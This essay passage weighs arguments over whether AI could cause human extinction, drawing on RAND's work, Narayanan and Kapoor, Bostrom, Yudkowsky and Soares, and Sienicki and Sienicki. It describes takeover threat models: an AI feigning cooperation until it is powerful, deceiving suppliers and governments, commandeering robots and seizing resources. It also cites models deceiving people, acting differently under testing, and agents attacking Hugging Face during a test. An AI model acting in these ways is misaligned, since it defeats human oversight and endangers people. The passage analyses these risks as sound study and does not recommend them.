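Vermeer says that an AI system's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless the system met all four of the team's conditions, including having extinction as its objective. The need for that objective is clearest in the disease scenario. An AI system that released a pathogen for some other reason would have little reason to pursue people on remote islands, so some of them would probably survive. The need is less clear in the greenhouse scenario, because the gas would heat the planet equally whatever its intended use. Still, no ordinary purpose requires hundreds of megatons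 of the gas, and somebody would probably object well before factories had made that much.

The study is limited in what it can show about intent, because the team imagined an AI system trying to cause extinction and worked out what it would need. This is a good test of whether such an attempt could succeed, but a weaker test of whether an AI system pursuing something else could kill everyone as a side effect. The study also leaves out disasters with survivors, such as an inadvertent nuclear war that killed billions.

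Other RAND researchers who studied war think AI is unlikely to trigger a major one directly. Leaders usually try to calm crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add further restraint. This is a reasonable reading of history, but several of these protections depend on leaders having accurate information and enough time to use it.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and monitoring diseases better, which would help whether a person, a machine or an accident started the disaster. He also supports AI safety research, which he considers worthwhile even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Because people care about AI's benefits and the danger is so uncertain, he does not conclude that governments should stop its development.

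### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against expecting catastrophe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they don't think doing so will require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

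Inventing a technology is much faster than learning to use it. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis, so it was much less useful for warning doctors who did not.

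This slow spread matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misaligned AI. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such power to a system that hadn't proved itself in less important jobs. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips quickly. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

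An AI system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI also helps them detect deception. Many defences don't depend on the model. Stronger computer security and infrastructure would protect against both a criminal using AI and an AI system causing harm without being told to.

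Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to accidents, and expect regulation to make companies bear the cost of poor safety, as it has in aviation. Safety has also affected which self-driving car companies succeeded. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo moved ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a failure could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the harm would remain even if its maker later went out of business. They would prevent this by limiting how much one company can control. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

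Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation won't remove it.

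Even in the asteroid comparison, the speculative risk deserved attention. A 2 per cent chance of a large impact was a good reason to measure the orbit carefully, and would have been a reason to prepare if the measurements had taken years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to setting speculative risks aside. It also disputes that people can rely on controlling AI systems without making sure the systems have the right goals.

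The Hugging Face intrusion supports the critics on one point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but this attack happened during testing, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't have prevented it. The sceptics can reply that the attack relied partly on ordinary security mistakes and that nobody is known to have been hurt.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. They argue that policymakers can't prevent every harm, so institutions must be able to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. Their position is therefore more cautious than its name suggests, but it still assumes that people will have the time and power to react.

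### Catastrophe as a side effect

The opposing argument starts with an AI system that is indifferent to people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a system could be extremely capable and still pursue something that seems pointless to us. He also argued that almost any final goal would give it the same instrumental goals, such as getting resources.

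One of Bostrom's examples is an AI system whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It turns the solar system into computing equipment to help with the calculation, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The system isn't hostile to them, but its goal doesn't require it to spare them. Bostrom also expected that such a system might cooperate while it was weak and stop when people could no longer control it. If he is right, the early tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on wouldn't reveal the danger.

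In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training won't give AI systems the goals that developers want. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine much more intelligent than people to end up with goals similarly far from what its training rewarded, and they expect that it could achieve those goals better by using the resources people need to live.

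They give several ways this could kill everyone. The machine might build so many power plants and factories that their waste heat makes the planet too hot for life. It might use up materials that humans depend on, or kill people to stop them building a rival machine. That killing would be intentional, at least by Ward and colleagues' definition, because it would be a means to the machine's goal. The heat would be a side effect, and neither would require a human who wanted anyone to die.

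A system that covered the Earth with factories wouldn't have to search for the last survivors, because its work would destroy the conditions they needed to live. This partly answers Vermeer's point that extinction needs an aim, but it assumes a machine powerful enough to reshape the planet despite human resistance. Vermeer was considering much less powerful tools.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the current course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in human extinction. It calls on governments to develop the ability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. These proposals are much easier to justify if a single failure could be final, leaving nobody to learn from it, than if AI systems are likely to fail in smaller ways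 first.

### Each step needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with Bostrom that hostility is unnecessary but are much more cautious about what follows. They explain the pull towards gaining resources by comparing the results a system expects from different plans. If V is the value that a plan is expected to achieve by the system's own standard, the system's standard favours getting more computing power when

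V(get more computing power) > V(do without it)

Extra options can never reduce the best result a system could achieve, as long as they are free and the old ones remain available. This comparison doesn't assume hatred or a desire for power. However, real resources take time and money to acquire, and taking them may provoke people to intervene. A trained system also may not detect the advantage or act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the idea that every capable AI system must seek power.

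They divide the path from an AI failure to extinction or another permanent loss into stages.

1. An AI system, or people using one, starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. The survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

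Stages may overlap, and some routes may skip some stages. Evidence for one stage doesn't establish the next. For example, the Hugging Face attack shows that agents can start a harmful process, but it provides almost no evidence about whether humanity could recover from a global disaster.

For Sienicki and Sienicki, a permanent loss could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. The last could happen gradually, without a catastrophe. People might hand over one decision after another because machines made them better, and each choice might be sensible, until nobody had a practical way to take control back. They write the overall risk as

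P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the permanent losses, C is a catastrophe affecting all of civilisation, p is the probability of C, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss if C happens. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these quantities, but an example with invented numbers shows why they matter. If p is 5 per cent and Q is 98 per cent, the catastrophe route adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control gradually, without a dramatic disaster, that route accounts for most of the total risk of 0.6 per cent. RAND's study doesn't cover gradual loss of control, because people would still be alive.

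Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating safeguards as independent, because preventing a disaster and recovering from it may require the same resources. Their framework is better at finding gaps in an argument than at estimating the danger, and it doesn't produce a probability that supports either side.

### Technologies that destroy by surprise

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares technological invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, but we keep inventing things, and we can't uninvent them.

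Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Governments have only a limited ability to prevent crimes or to solve global problems together, and among billions of people, some will always have destructive motives. He describes four kinds of vulnerability, only some of which involve a wish to do harm.

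| Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | Does anyone want the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | Anyone can make a very destructive weapon from ordinary materials | Yes, a few people |
| A safe first strike | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack first | Yes, perhaps as a means of defence |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage, which adds up | No |
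| Surprising strangelets | A technology turns out to have a hidden danger when somebody tries it | No |

Some people feared that a particle accelerator might create strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Physicists have given strong reasons to think this won't happen. Like the feared ignition of the atmosphere, this danger would depend entirely on facts about nature, not on anyone's motives.

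Harm from many small acts is easier to imagine because it has already happened with leaded petrol and CFCs. Neither threatened to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but how much damage they did depended on their chemistry and on how quickly people noticed the harm.

The urn shows that an unintended catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. As with the nuclear false alarms, the lack of a disaster so far is only weak evidence of safety. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so no record that people can examine will include one.

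Bostrom's argument can also support people who emphasise malicious use. If a weapon became cheap and easy enough to make, it would take only one person in a million who wanted mass death to cause it. Better policing might stop that person, but it would not prevent an accident caused by a physicist who had overlooked a reaction. Preventing that kind of accident requires checking the science before trying the technology, and possibly waiting when the answer is unclear.

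### Planning and resources

Both sides accept that a catastrophe involving AI would probably need planning, resources and know-how. They disagree over whether an AI system could do the planning instead of a human, and whether it could get the resources without people knowingly helping it.

The evidence on planning is mixed. OpenAI's agents planned the Hugging Face attack without a person directing them, but they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. A plan to cause a global catastrophe would take much longer, and many people would be trying to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think future systems will be far better planners than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence", as usually described, is a coherent idea. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which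 capabilities could lead to a loss of control. It adds that models may behave differently when tested, which makes the question harder to settle.

The sceptics have a stronger case today on resources. An AI system can't enrich uranium or run a chemical plant with words alone, and people control the buildings, materials and electricity it would need. Vermeer's conditions include getting human help, but the helpers needn't understand what they are helping with. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were building a bomb. An AI system might order parts from one company and hire another to assemble them, with each believing it was doing ordinary business. However, the US government enforced the Manhattan Project's secrecy, while an AI system would have to deceive governments as well as suppliers.

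Robots could reduce a hostile AI's need for human help. RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving such an AI, though it thinks existing safety practices could reduce this risk if companies applied them properly. The AI would be using robots that people had bought for cleaning, deliveries or factory work. It is much less certain whether the AI could maintain them, power them and replace their parts without human workers.

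Some barriers work regardless of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping biological weapons when someone tries to buy the materials. A supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous pathogen's genes without proper checks can block a terrorist, a careless researcher or an AI agent that has misunderstood its task.
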